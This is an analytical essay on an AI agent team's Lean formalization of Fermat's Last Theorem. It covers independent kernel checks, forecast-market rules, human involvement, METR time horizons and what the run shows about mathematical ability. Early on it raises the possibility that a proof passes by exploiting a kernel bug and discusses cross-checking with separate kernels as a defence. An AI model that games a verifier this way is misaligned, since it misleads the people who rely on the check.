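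On the other hand, the agents had less need to cheat than somebody trying to refute the Collatz conjecture, because they were following a proof that works. A single exploit could have made the kernel accept the theorem on the first day, but the agents spent eleven days proving the expected intermediate results, whose statements other agents had reviewed. An awkward lemma could still rely on an exploit. Searching the source for the few commands that send definitions directly to the kernel would be an easy way to look for one, though Anthropic's timeline does not mention such a search.

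Checking the proof with more kernels would also help. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares proof checkers for Lean, listed 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. The tests include 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject, and both nanoda and the official kernel rejected all of them. The fastest program checked Mathlib in about a minute of computing time, against 34 minutes for the official kernel. The August proof takes 20 times as long as Mathlib to compile. If checking it also takes 20 times as long, the fastest program would need about 21 minutes. The site's tests do not include the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is much larger than Mathlib, the largest valid test.

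So the independent check largely removes the worry for this proof. The result would be wrong only if the proof exploited flaws in two separate programs, and no sign of that has appeared. Checking it with three or four more kernels would make such an exploit far-fetched and would take very little effort.

### How the forecast questions come out

The theorem thus has a computer-checked proof by any reasonable standard. Forecast questions about it use other standards, so the same event produces different answers.

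| Question or promise | What it requires | Effect of the August formalization |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 2026 | A merge into Mathlib by 31 December 2026 | Resolves no unless somebody merges a proof in time |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by end of 2028 | A proof in Lean's main library, or in a public repository that the Lean community has merged or accepted | Should resolve yes, if someone decides what "accepted" means |
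| Modularity theorem by 1 May 2029 | A full formal proof that anyone can download | Stays open |
| The Imperial project's goal for 2029 | A proof in the project's code that the theorem follows from results known in the 1980s | Stays open |

Searches found no record that any of the three Manifold markets had resolved, and no public dispute about them. The latest prices found all predate the run.

The 2026 market on Manifold is the clearest mismatch. Its title is about whether somebody will completely formalize the proof in Lean in 2026. That has happened, but the rule requires a merge into Mathlib, so a trader who correctly predicted a complete formalization and bought yes will almost certainly lose. The rule also requires the formalization to cover the whole theorem, not only special cases such as the regular primes. The August formalization meets this requirement because it covers all exponents,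 although it uses the earlier work on regular primes for the smallest ones.

The rule in Manifold's *Which theorems will be officially formally proven in Lean* is looser and harder to apply. The proof is in a public repository, so the remaining question is whether the Lean community has accepted it, and no committee accepts proofs on the community's behalf. Buzzard's successful check and his congratulations to Anthropic are about as close to acceptance as could be expected, but a trader could still argue that one professor's approval is not the community's. The word "officially" in the title makes the rule even harder to apply because it suggests a procedure that does not exist.

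The modularity market on Manifold has the best rule of the three. It requires only a full formal proof that the public can download, in any proof assistant, and does not mention a library. The August formalization does not satisfy it, because the agents proved only the modularity they needed for the Frey curve, while the modularity theorem covers every elliptic curve over the rational numbers. Wiles's proof did not cover the general case either, so a headline about a machine formalizing his proof could easily mislead readers into thinking this market had resolved too.

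The Imperial project's promise is different in kind. The goal in the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* has the form "if A, then B", where A stands for the results known in the 1980s and B is Fermat's Last Theorem. Once B has a proof, "if A, then B" is true whatever A is, and the Lean proof is a single short expression that takes A and ignores it:

```
fun _ => flt
```

Here `flt` is the name of the finished proof, so on a literal reading anyone could now complete the reduction in a minute by importing the August code. Nobody would accept that as the result of a five-year grant, so the promise was never only to show that the implication is true. The proof must also go through the 1980s results by the modern route, in code that people can read and reuse. Buzzard takes the same view on Xena, where he says the August work formalizes more than he had promised but does not end his project.

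The broader questions and bets about arbitrary proofs are unaffected, since one success with a theorem that the company chose itself cannot settle them.

### A better rule

Most of this trouble was avoidable. The following rule uses only tools that exist and leaves little to anyone's judgement:

> This question resolves yes if, by the deadline, somebody has published source code that proves the statement in the attached reference file, which imports only a named release of Mathlib and asserts Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Comparator must confirm that the statements match. The code must compile as a single project, contain no `sorry`, and use no axioms except propext, Quot.sound and Classical.choice. Lean's kernel and at least one separately written kernel must accept the whole proof. Both must be the newest releases on the day of the check, and the report must name the versions.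 Somebody whom the authors neither employ nor pay must also have repeated the check with at least one of the kernels and published the outcome. The proof does not have to be in Mathlib or any other library, and it may prove intermediate theorems only in the cases it needs. The date that counts is the day the code became public, and the checks may follow up to six months later. The question resolves 60 days after the last check, unless somebody has shown by then that the proof exploits a bug.

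The attached file prevents arguments about what the theorem says, and it has to exist before betting starts. The condition about versions comes from the Collatz case, in which the outcome depended on a week-old copy of nanoda. Experts get 60 days to look for tricks, much longer than the 48 hours in the $256 wager, because a proof can have millions of lines.

The code became public on 4 September 2026, and Buzzard reported his check the same day. Under this rule, the question would have resolved yes in early November if Anthropic had named the versions of Lean and nanoda it used. A stricter rule could also require the outside checker to use a computer the authors do not control. This would have delayed the answer until somebody rented such a computer, but would not have changed the date that counts.

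Questions about a Mathlib merge or the general modularity theorem are also worth asking, with titles that name those targets. A question about AI also needs a condition on who or what wrote the proof. This condition is harder to write than the others because checking the finished code with a kernel doesn't reveal how much of the work people did.

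## How much of the work was the machine's, and what it shows about long tasks

Anthropic says that Claude worked "largely autonomously". According to the company's timeline, people commented on priorities and offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal. People could still have mattered in other ways, because somebody had to choose the theorem, build the tools and decide what to do when the first attempts failed.

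### Who did what

| Part of the work | Who did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the theorem | Tianyi Peng | Anthropic |
| Stating the goal in Lean | A person, in one line | Anthropic |
| Finding the mathematical route | Wiles, Taylor and others, as set out in the 1995 exposition | Anthropic, and Buzzard's reading of the code |
| Choosing that exposition | Anthropic does not say | – |
| Order of work | Mostly the agents, with occasional remarks from people | Anthropic |
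| Intermediate statements and proofs | The agents, who adapted 106 files from two earlier Lean projects | Anthropic, and credits in the published code |
| Prove2Me and the agents' software | Peng, his collaborators and his team at Anthropic | Chen and colleagues, and Anthropic |
| Abandoning the first setup | Peng's team | Anthropic |

The 106 adapted files are only about 0.2% of the proof's 60,474 files, but the proof depends on them. Without the earlier work on regular primes, the agents would have had to prove the cases of exponents 5, 7 and 13 themselves.

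Claude relied on Mathlib and the 1995 exposition, but a human team would have used them too, so the work is no less Claude's. But the result is a weaker guide to subjects that lack such a library or exposition.

Anthropic quotes two of Peng's remarks to the agents: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The first contains some mathematical judgment. A Jacobian is an abelian variety attached to a curve, and Mazur's argument, Ribet's argument and the Eichler–Shimura congruence all use the Jacobians of modular curves. Peng was pointing out that their absence was holding up several branches. The agents might have worked this out by counting the open statements in the graph that needed Jacobians, but he may have saved them some time. Anthropic does not say how many such remarks he made.

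At least one other person, a reviewer, followed the mathematics closely. A remark by the reviewer led Claude to work out which of Mazur's arguments the agents had used, but it came about five hours after the agents had finished that part, too late to help. Anthropic doesn't say whether human readers caught any errors elsewhere.

Outsiders can confirm only some of this. Anyone can compare the adapted files with the originals, and Buzzard has confirmed the route. Outsiders can also safely conclude that machines wrote nearly all of the code, because Mathlib's contributors needed eight and a half years to write 2.25 million lines, and no group of people could have quietly written 13 million. But people could have given the agents many mathematical hints in a chat window without leaving any trace in the Lean files. Anthropic is the only source for the claim that people supplied no mathematics,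 and for the eleven days. In the comment that the company published, Buzzard attributes the eleven days to "Anthropic researchers".

Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts at this theorem failed, though it mentions that some did. In a Hacker News discussion of the announcement (jlebar, 2026), one reader wondered whether the run was a small part of a huge budget spent trying many theorems, with the failures left out, but nothing suggests spending on that scale.

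A forecast question could handle this by requiring the developer to publish every message people sent to the agents and to list all earlier attempts. The proof would count as the AI's work if no message contained a definition, a proof or an idea for one. Peng's two published remarks would pass that test.

### From years to eleven days

A simple inference from the result is that AI can now do tasks that take people years, since people had expected the formalization to take years and Claude finished it.

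Most earlier forecasts ran to years, but nobody knows how long people would have needed, because no human team has done the work. Joseph Myers's illustrative figures from 2023 ranged from 10 to 500 person-years.

The length of the finished proof doesn't show how long the work would have taken people. Chen and colleagues estimate that the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which produced 85,000 lines, took roughly eighteen months of community effort. At that pace, the proof's 13 million lines would take about 230 years, but people would have written a far shorter proof with less repetition.

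### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a more careful way to express ability in human time. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and scores each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to finish it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If h is the horizon and t is the time a person needs, the usual fitted curve gives the model's chance of success as

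1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. If β were 1, the model would complete one in eleven of the tasks that take ten times its horizon.

By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, few of which were long enough to test such models. METR (2026) had enlarged the task set in January, when the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) still called the set "nearly saturated".

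Treating Fermat's Last Theorem as a task on this scale gives an implausible result. Myers's lowest figure, 10 person-years, is about 20,000 working hours, or nearly 1,700 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. With β = 1, the formula would give that model about a 1 in 1,700 chance of success. Horizons had been doubling roughly every four months, so the trend would not reach 20,000 hours until about September 2029. The August run used a newer model than Opus 4.6, but that model would have to be about three years ahead of the trend.

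The measure is also uncertain well below 20,000 hours. METR's usual method assumes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty also stays nearly flat over some range between a day and ten years.

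The human times can also be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR estimates the human time for tasks that no person completed. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change the doubling time. By comparison, Myers's figures for Fermat's Last Theorem differ by a factor of 50.

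A time horizon also requires a success rate, and this theorem has one success after an unknown number of failures with a different setup. The other reported projects on Prove2Me do not supply a rate either, because they are all successes that somebody chose to report. Anthropic researchers later took three days and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Chen and colleagues describe several other completed projects. DAPLab says the platform now has 186 projects. The share of these that agents finish within a fixed time and budget would be more informative.

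### Why this long task suited machines

The work split into pieces that one agent could finish in one session. If 50 agents worked around the clock, they had about 13,000 agent-hours for 30,300 theorems, or an average of 26 minutes each. Anthropic says only that there were "dozens" of agents, so this average is rough. Some theorems took much longer, but no agent had to do anything close to a year's work alone.

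Splitting a task into steps does not help much if mistakes can go undetected. Suppose a project has 29,511 steps, an agent gets each one right with probability 0.999, and nobody checks. The chance that every step is right is 0.999 to the power 29,511, or about 1.5 in ten trillion. Now suppose a program rejects every wrong step and the agent can try again. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the agent needs ten attempts per step on average, or about 295,000 in all. The low success rate means the project takes more computation, but the agent still eventually finishes.

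Lean's kernel checked the proofs in this way. The comparison makes the work sound easier than it was, because retrying works only if the statement is true and the agents are able to prove it. One statement that was impossible to prove could have blocked every theorem that depended on it, and the kernel cannot generate a replacement. The agents had to find statements that were true, provable and sufficient to prove the next theorem. The published literature gave them the outline, but not the thousands of small statements needed to fill it in.

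The agents seem to have done this efficiently, since only about 3% of the theorems they proved were unnecessary. That figure excludes statements they abandoned before proving, and Anthropic does not say how many there were. The agents could also change the plan without losing finished work. On 13 August, the number of proved theorems that the final theorem relied on fell for a while because the dependencies between statements changed.

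The shared graph also served as the agents' memory, which the first attempts had lacked. DAPLab concludes that agents' environments "matter as much as the models themselves". DAPLab has an interest in that conclusion because it helped to build the platform, but the collapse of the first attempts does suggest that these agents could not keep a project of this size organized unaided. The agents and the platform share credit for the achievement, but the use of the graph doesn't disqualify it, since people also rely on notes and version control.

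### Mistakes, changes of plan and estimates

The timeline contains several good decisions about when to give up on an idea. Early on 15 August, while working on a lemma about a group acting on a ring-shaped region, Claude found an attractive proof that counted the zeros of a function on a circle. It checked that the idea still worked when zeros were repeated, but then returned to its earlier plan because the agents had not yet proved the counting theorem that the proof required. The next evening Claude set aside a hard statement about modular forms because proving it might have taken all night. It chose an algebraic formulation instead, which could use results the agents already had.

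The agents also made elementary mistakes. On 14 August Claude needed the class number of a number system attached to the prime 11. Here the class number counts the terms in a sum of fractions, each of the form 1/n for a whole number n, whose total must be (11 − 1)/24 = 5/12. Claude first gave the class number as 1 from memory, then saw that 5/12 can't be written as a single fraction 1/n. The correct class number is 2, and the sum is 1/4 + 1/6. Another agent had already given 2, and Claude accepted it.

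On the same day, one of its calculations contradicted a published result of Ribet's, and when it rechecked, it found that it had missed a step. Both cases show agents making mistakes and recovering from them. Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics in these excerpts, and because Claude chose most of them, they cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

The agents were poor at judging how long work would take. They estimated "1–3 weeks" for the rest of Mazur's part, and even one week was more than ten times too long. They estimated "weeks" for the Langlands–Tunnell step, which Claude finished in an afternoon. If that meant two weeks, the estimate was about 150 times too long.

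These estimates may have been labels for difficulty, based on how long people would take, rather than ordinary forecasts. Claude called one theorem "months-class on this site" and said that the Langlands–Tunnell step was "lettered" weeks. If "weeks" was about right for a person, Claude did weeks of human work in an afternoon. That would be evidence for the broader inference, but nobody has timed a person on that step, and Claude had a head start from its own earlier proof.

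Bad estimates did little visible harm here because the agents could keep working until no open statements remained under the final theorem. In a project without such a stopping point, an agent that misjudges time may give up early or spend its budget on the wrong work.

### A long task without a checker

Agents made these mistakes in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026). The study gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about how language models take on different personas, and the other was about how to detect when tables of data had changed too much for an AI model to handle reliably.

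Each project ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate computing credits and full web access. One of the original paper's authors then graded each result as if reviewing it for the conference. Neither agent could find the human answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The graders found the initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but criticized the small or hand-picked datasets, the conclusions that the experiments did not support, and the writing, which was hard to follow.

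Both agents gave up on their best ideas too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. In a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent instead spent its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

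These agents could send drafts to AI reviewing tools and to a separate referee agent, which never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews included many of the criticisms that the human graders later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less, until the papers were honest but contained little of substance.

On Prove2Me, the agents weakened Mazur's, Ribet's and other theorems to the cases they needed. But nobody could edit the card for Fermat's Last Theorem, so the weaker results still had to be strong enough to prove it. A research question has no such fixed endpoint. The researcher has to decide what would count as an answer, and these agents were worst at that.

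They also never abandoned a failing project and started again. In the Fermat effort, the people on Peng's team did this, changing the whole setup when the first attempts failed. Anthropic does not report that any agent suggested the change.

Besides the difference in checking, the August run used a stronger model, more agents and far more money than the research projects. Its output alone would have cost about $300,000 at list price, 100 times the budget of each project. A bigger budget would probably not have saved the papers, since two agents left most of their budgets unused, but a stronger model might have. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company restricts that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

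The study also covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the results. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The study therefore provides modest evidence that agents struggle with open-ended research, and little about newer models.

Later evidence supports this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

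Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend suggests. He bases this on figures released by OpenAI and Google and uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less.

Agents can speed up research that they cannot finish alone. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported on 5 November that the company had made about two years of progress in one year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that people remained in control and that much of the gain came from researchers using AI as an assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

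### Which long tasks the result covers

Lean confirmed that the August proof is correct, but the code is poor in several ways that Lean did not check. In the assessment that Anthropic published, Claude says the code is not readable as mathematics. It has no comments, because Anthropic removed the agents' notes before release. About two in five statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, compared with two in Mathlib itself. The goal did not require readable or reusable code, so these flaws are not evidence that the agents could not have written any. They do show that a proof's correctness is little evidence of qualities that nobody tested.

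The run therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about years. A group of agents can complete a project that would take people years, provided the goal is exact, the work splits into exactly stated pieces, and a program can check each piece with little computation. Axiom's later formalization of the Stacks Project fits this description. Proving that a large program meets a complete mathematical specification would also fit, although somebody would first have to write the specification and make sure it was right. The run gives much less reason to expect agents to manage years of work in which people have to judge the result, or in which a failed attempt wastes more than computing time.

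Buzzard still has to deliver additions to Mathlib and a guide to the modern proof. Both are work of that kind, within the same area of mathematics. Lean can check the proofs in both, but people will have to decide whether the definitions suit the library and whether the guide helps them understand the argument.

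## What the result shows about mathematical ability

Some mathematicians explain other people's proofs very well but rarely find their own, and some who find proofs never write a definition that anybody else uses. A single verdict on whether AI is now good at mathematics would hide such differences, so it is more useful to assess five abilities separately: translating a written argument into code, filling the gaps that authors leave, choosing definitions that work, building theory that others can use, and discovering new mathematics. The August run is strong evidence that Claude can translate and fill gaps, and reasonable evidence that it can choose workable definitions. The run provides little evidence about whether Claude can build theory, and none about whether it can discover new mathematics.

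### Translating a written argument

The finished proof is the best evidence that the work was translation, because as far as Buzzard can tell, it follows the early literature throughout.

An example from 8 August shows what this involves at its simplest. To handle points of order 19 on elliptic curves, the agents needed a formula that produces a point on the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15. The formula sets x = N/D and y = (S − D²)/(2D²), where N, D and S are certain expressions. While reviewing the statement, Claude put these values into the equation and cleared the denominators. The left side became S² − D⁴ and the right side 4N³D + 4N²D² − 36ND³ − 60D⁴, so the point lies on the curve exactly when

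S² = D(4N³ + 4N²D − 36ND² − 59D³).

Claude already had this identity from a numerical check, so it accepted the statement on the condition that D is not zero. A Lean statement has to account for that condition, which a textbook can leave to the reader.

Translation also requires understanding why an author made an assumption. On 13 August, while planning the proof of a statement about two-dimensional Galois representations, Claude examined why the statement excluded p = 2. The hypothesis gave information only about traces, but the argument also needed determinants. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix A is (tr(A)² − tr(A²))/2, so it can be computed from traces unless 2 is zero, as it is modulo 2, because the formula divides by 2.

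Some of the work was ordinary programming. Two days later a file failed with puzzling errors because Mathlib uses the name Gamma both for a function of a complex variable and for a family of matrix groups. Claude found the mix-up and fixed it by writing the full name.

### Filling the gaps that authors leave

On the afternoon of 11 August, Claude was checking the Taylor–Wiles step, which requires a certain cohomology group to be zero, meaning that the obstruction it measures is absent. Claude remembered that the prime 5 needs special care here, but not why. The reason mattered because Wiles sometimes switches from the prime 3 to the prime 5 in his argument.

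Claude went through half-remembered conditions from the literature until it found the reason. For a large group of 2 × 2 matrices modulo 5, a closely related cohomology group is not zero. Claude then had to check whether this invalidated the proof. The cohomology group in the proof differs from the nonzero one by a twist, which records how the symmetries of the algebraic numbers move the fifth roots of unity. The twist removes the obstruction if some symmetry moves those roots without changing the matrices. If no symmetry did this, the image of the representation, up to scalar factors, would have a cyclic quotient of order 4. In the exceptional case, that image is the group of all permutations of five objects or the group of even permutations. Neither has such a quotient, because the largest commutative quotient of the first has order 2 and that of the second is trivial. The exception therefore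 does not affect the proof.

Two hours earlier, Claude had found a shortcut while trying to show that a space of automorphic forms is finite-dimensional. It had been arguing that a certain operator is compact, a strong property that takes a good deal of analysis to establish, when it noticed that Godement's short inequality gives the result without compactness. An expert author would choose the easier route without comment, but a program that only transcribed sentences would not have looked for one.

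Claude also caught some of its own errors. On the last afternoon it was checking that a certain kind of map is unique. Let φ be a map from one abelian variety, E, to another, A, and let f and g be maps from A back to E. Suppose that composing φ with either f or g, in either order, gives multiplication by a number N. Claude's first calculation gave Nf(x) = Ng(x) for every point x of A, and it was about to cancel the N. That would have been a mistake, because multiplication by N can send different points to the same point. Claude noticed ("Wrong side!") and rearranged the calculation. Applying g, then φ, then f to x gives f(Nx) when the first two maps are grouped, and Ng(x), which equals g(Nx), when the last two are grouped. Hence f(Nx) = g(Nx), and because every point of A is N times some point, f = g.

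Other gaps were harder to close. On 9 August, Claude relied on a claim that the coefficients in a family of power series have bounded denominators. After another agent objected, Claude checked the series for 1/(pj + 1), where j is a standard modular function, and found ever higher powers of p in the denominators. It gave up its planned proof but noted that the statement might still be true.

The finished code is the evidence of mathematical ability, since nobody could have filled in 2,000 or more pages' worth of omitted steps by copying. These selected passages only illustrate that ability, and they also suggest that Claude filled many gaps partly from memory. In the passage about the prime 5, it calls the exception "famous" and recalls the number of the relevant lemma in the 1995 exposition. Claude would have much less to remember when filling a gap in a paper from last month.

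### Choosing definitions that work

Mathlib lacked many of the necessary definitions, so the agents wrote their own, and these worked in all the later proofs that relied on them. This required distinguishing between similar objects. On 15 August, Claude concluded that part of a geometric model was affine, meaning that a single ring of functions describes it completely. It then noticed that this part contained a complete projective line, which is impossible in an affine space. Claude had confused two models of the same space, only one of which is affine.

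The result is weaker evidence of skill at making definitions than of skill at translation, because the agents' definitions had to serve only one proof. A formalization also rarely requires new concepts. Mathematicians had defined modular curves and Hecke algebras long before, and the agents had to find a way to express them in Lean.

### Can other people use the theory?

The proof contains a lot of modern number theory, but it is a poor library. Its theorems are restricted, so someone who wants Ribet's theorem for another purpose would have to prove it again. About two in five statements are repeated, so a user looking for a lemma may find dozens of copies and no main version. The proof also lacks comments and takes almost six hours to build.

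The code is also fragile. According to Claude's assessment, which Anthropic published, moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files. About 11,700 files set their own limits on how long Lean may work on a proof, some at 2,000 times Lean's default, while Mathlib has five such settings.

The fragility comes partly from how the agents worked. Lean can simplify expressions automatically using facts from its library that people have marked for this purpose, so a new fact in the library can change how an old proof runs. The agents' software protected each proof with a generated preamble that switches off many of these facts. The preambles make up 31% of the code by size. They help an isolated proof keep working but make it harder to combine with anything else.

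Even if the code were better, there would still be too few reviewers. According to Claude's assessment, Mathlib had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting in mid-2026. Its rules also require contributors to understand everything an AI wrote for them, and nobody understands 13 million lines of code.

Claude replied to these criticisms that people could use the code as a "worked reference". For example, a mathematician writing a general theory of Néron models for Mathlib could look up which small lemmas the agents needed and in what order they proved them. This seems realistic, because finding such an order is a large part of the work. Using the code this way would be easier if Anthropic had not removed the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Prove2Me requires an explanation in words with each proof, so there should be material for better documentation. Anthropic did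 give Buzzard a set of web pages for exploring the code, and he found them easier to use than Lean.

Buzzard sounds more favourable, since he thinks machine-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on. He points to the proof's many layers, and the agents did build each layer on earlier ones. But they were all working towards the same theorem and could add whatever was missing, whereas someone using the code for another purpose would have to work within its restrictions. The proof is therefore stronger evidence for Buzzard's claim that machines can build on machine-written code than for the claim that other people can build on this code.

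Mathlib is no longer the only place such work could go. Lean Pool archives completed formalizations written by people or machines, with search and documentation, but does not try to combine them into one library. Tau Ceti, an AI-managed project, does aim to build a unified library. An archive would preserve the Fermat proof and make it easier to find, but it would not generalize the restricted theorems.

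### Discovering new mathematics

On the Xena blog, Buzzard says mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the work, but a good deal about autoformalization. No passage from the run contradicts him. Godement's inequality and the exception at the prime 5 were both already in the literature, and Claude's contribution was to see where they applied.

Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who helped narrow the terms of the Marcus–Brundage bet, gave an interview no later than March 2026 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. He named several signs of discovery that he had not yet seen: an interesting new definition, good taste in questions, the development of a theory, and a technique without a clear precursor. The August run showed none of these signs, and nobody had asked the agents for them.

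Better evidence about discovery comes from other projects. In August, OpenAI announced results from an internal version of its model Astra on ten open problems, each with a Lean proof. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that the company put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, and that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the model had also failed on other major problems. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the next day, independent mathematicians checked the proof's 17 million lines of Lean with several programs.

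The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis also makes the readability problem worse. Anyone who can't follow the Fermat code can read Wiles's proof instead, but Alpöge released no conventional paper for the Riemann proof. Litt had imagined such a case in the interview, an uncommented Lean proof from which people could hardly extract an argument. He sees a theorem mainly as a test of whether somebody has understood a subject, and by that standard a correct proof that nobody can follow leaves most of the work undone.

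Formalization may still help with discovery. Anthropic says Claude often writes Lean while looking for a new proof and seems to test its ideas with the partial results, much as it would with a numerical experiment. If so, the skills shown in the Fermat run are useful for research, although the run did not test how much they help.

### From one theorem to the modern literature

Buzzard expects that if machines can formalize thousands of pages in eleven days, people will start formalizing new research as it appears. He hopes this will make refereeing less painful and expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts". He also wants to learn whether he is right to worry about the Langlands program, a large network of theorems and conjectures linking number theory to other fields.

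The range of mathematics in the proof supports him. He lists algebra, harmonic analysis, geometry and number theory, so success did not depend on one narrow technique. Vinogradov's theorem, which Anthropic researchers formalized in three days with three consumer subscriptions, adds a different kind of argument. To show that a large odd number n is a sum of three primes, one starts with

∫₀¹ S(α)³ e^(−2πinα) dα, where S(α) = Σ e^(2πipα) over the primes p ≤ n.

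The integral counts the ways of writing n as an ordered sum of three primes, because every term in which the primes do not add up to n integrates to zero. The difficult part is estimating S(α) well enough to show that the count is positive. This is the Hardy–Littlewood circle method, which consists largely of inequalities, unlike the mostly algebraic proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

There are four reasons to doubt how much the result shows about mathematical ability: experts had checked Wiles's proof for thirty years, the agents had an excellent exposition to follow, the target was famous, and Anthropic spent a lot on it. The work on Vinogradov's theorem addresses only the last reason, by showing that a small budget can be enough when the mathematics is old and well explained. That theorem dates from 1937 and is standard textbook material.

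The quality of the exposition is a fairly weak objection, because the agents also had to prove most of what the 1995 account cites and must have dealt with much less convenient sources. The fame of the theorem is a stronger objection, because a language model has probably read many discussions of Wiles's proof, and in several passages Claude cites propositions from the literature by number. The thirty years of checking also matter, because when an agent fails to prove a lemma, the kernel can't show whether the lemma is false. If agents get stuck on a new paper, somebody still has to find out whether the lemma they can't prove is true.

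### The Annals Challenge

Buzzard's team had already prepared a broader test. On 13 August 2026, while the Claude agents were still working, he announced 50 Lean statements of theorems published since 2020 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. In Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, he puts this at around 20% of the journal's papers in that period. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact figure as 50 of 207, or 24%. The dataset contains no Lean proofs, so anyone who wants to meet the challenge must supply them.

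The team first rated how hard it would be to state each paper's main theorem, from 1 (Mathlib already has every definition) to 5 (writing the definitions would be a major research project). Outsiders could submit proofs from 17 August, the day the agents finished Fermat's Last Theorem. By 2 October they had proved 40 of the 50 theorems.

| Difficulty of stating the theorem | Papers | Statements written | Proofs accepted by 2 October |
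|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | – |
| Total | 207 | 50 | 40 |

The results on these 40 theorems are better evidence about AI's ability in modern mathematics than the Fermat proof, because the theorems are recent, most are not famous outside their fields, and the companies that tried to prove them did not choose them. Axiom's system proved all 40. A system using GPT-5.6 Sol proved 34, and one using DeepSeek V4 proved 33, so the ability is not confined to one company.

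Browning and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled evaluation, because they did not standardize budgets, numbers of attempts, human help or access to the original papers. An accepted proof is therefore not necessarily a translation of the published one, and readers cannot use the results to estimate what an average paper would cost.

The 80% success rate also applies only to theorems that people could state. Nearly three-quarters of the statements have a rating of 1, while 63% of the journal's papers have a rating of 3 or more. Machines had proved the main theorems of 19% of all 207 papers. Even that figure doesn't show how machines would have done on the other papers, since a theorem that is hard to state may have an easy proof, and the reverse can also be true. Several of the 50 theorems concern finite groups and have elementary statements, but their published proofs depend on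 the classification of finite simple groups, which takes more than ten thousand pages and which nobody has formalized.

Even specialists made mistakes when stating theorems. The team spent ten months writing the statements by hand and reviewed each one, then had AI models audit them. The audits found mistakes by the team in 11 of the 50 statements. In another 7, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one paper gives an upper bound that contains the factor log ℓ and does not exclude ℓ = 1. In that case the bound is zero, but the quantity it is supposed to bound is positive.

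Such slips are easy to repair, but they point to a difference from Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated using only whole numbers and powers. In much of modern mathematics, the theorem's statement itself involves Shimura varieties or automorphic representations. Browning and colleagues say both are among the topics that often cannot even be stated in Mathlib. To formalize such a theorem, somebody has to decide whether the definitions are right, which the kernel cannot do. Buzzard's hope of checking the Langlands program depends on these definitions. Browning and colleagues suggest borrowing some from Tau Ceti, but add that people would have to review every one.

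### Why ability may stay uneven

Litt told Epoch AI that mathematical research requires many skills, and that even professional mathematicians cannot easily do one another's work. He suggested thinking of a model as one mathematician, very good at certain problems and bad at others. He expected models to remain uneven if they kept developing in the same way.

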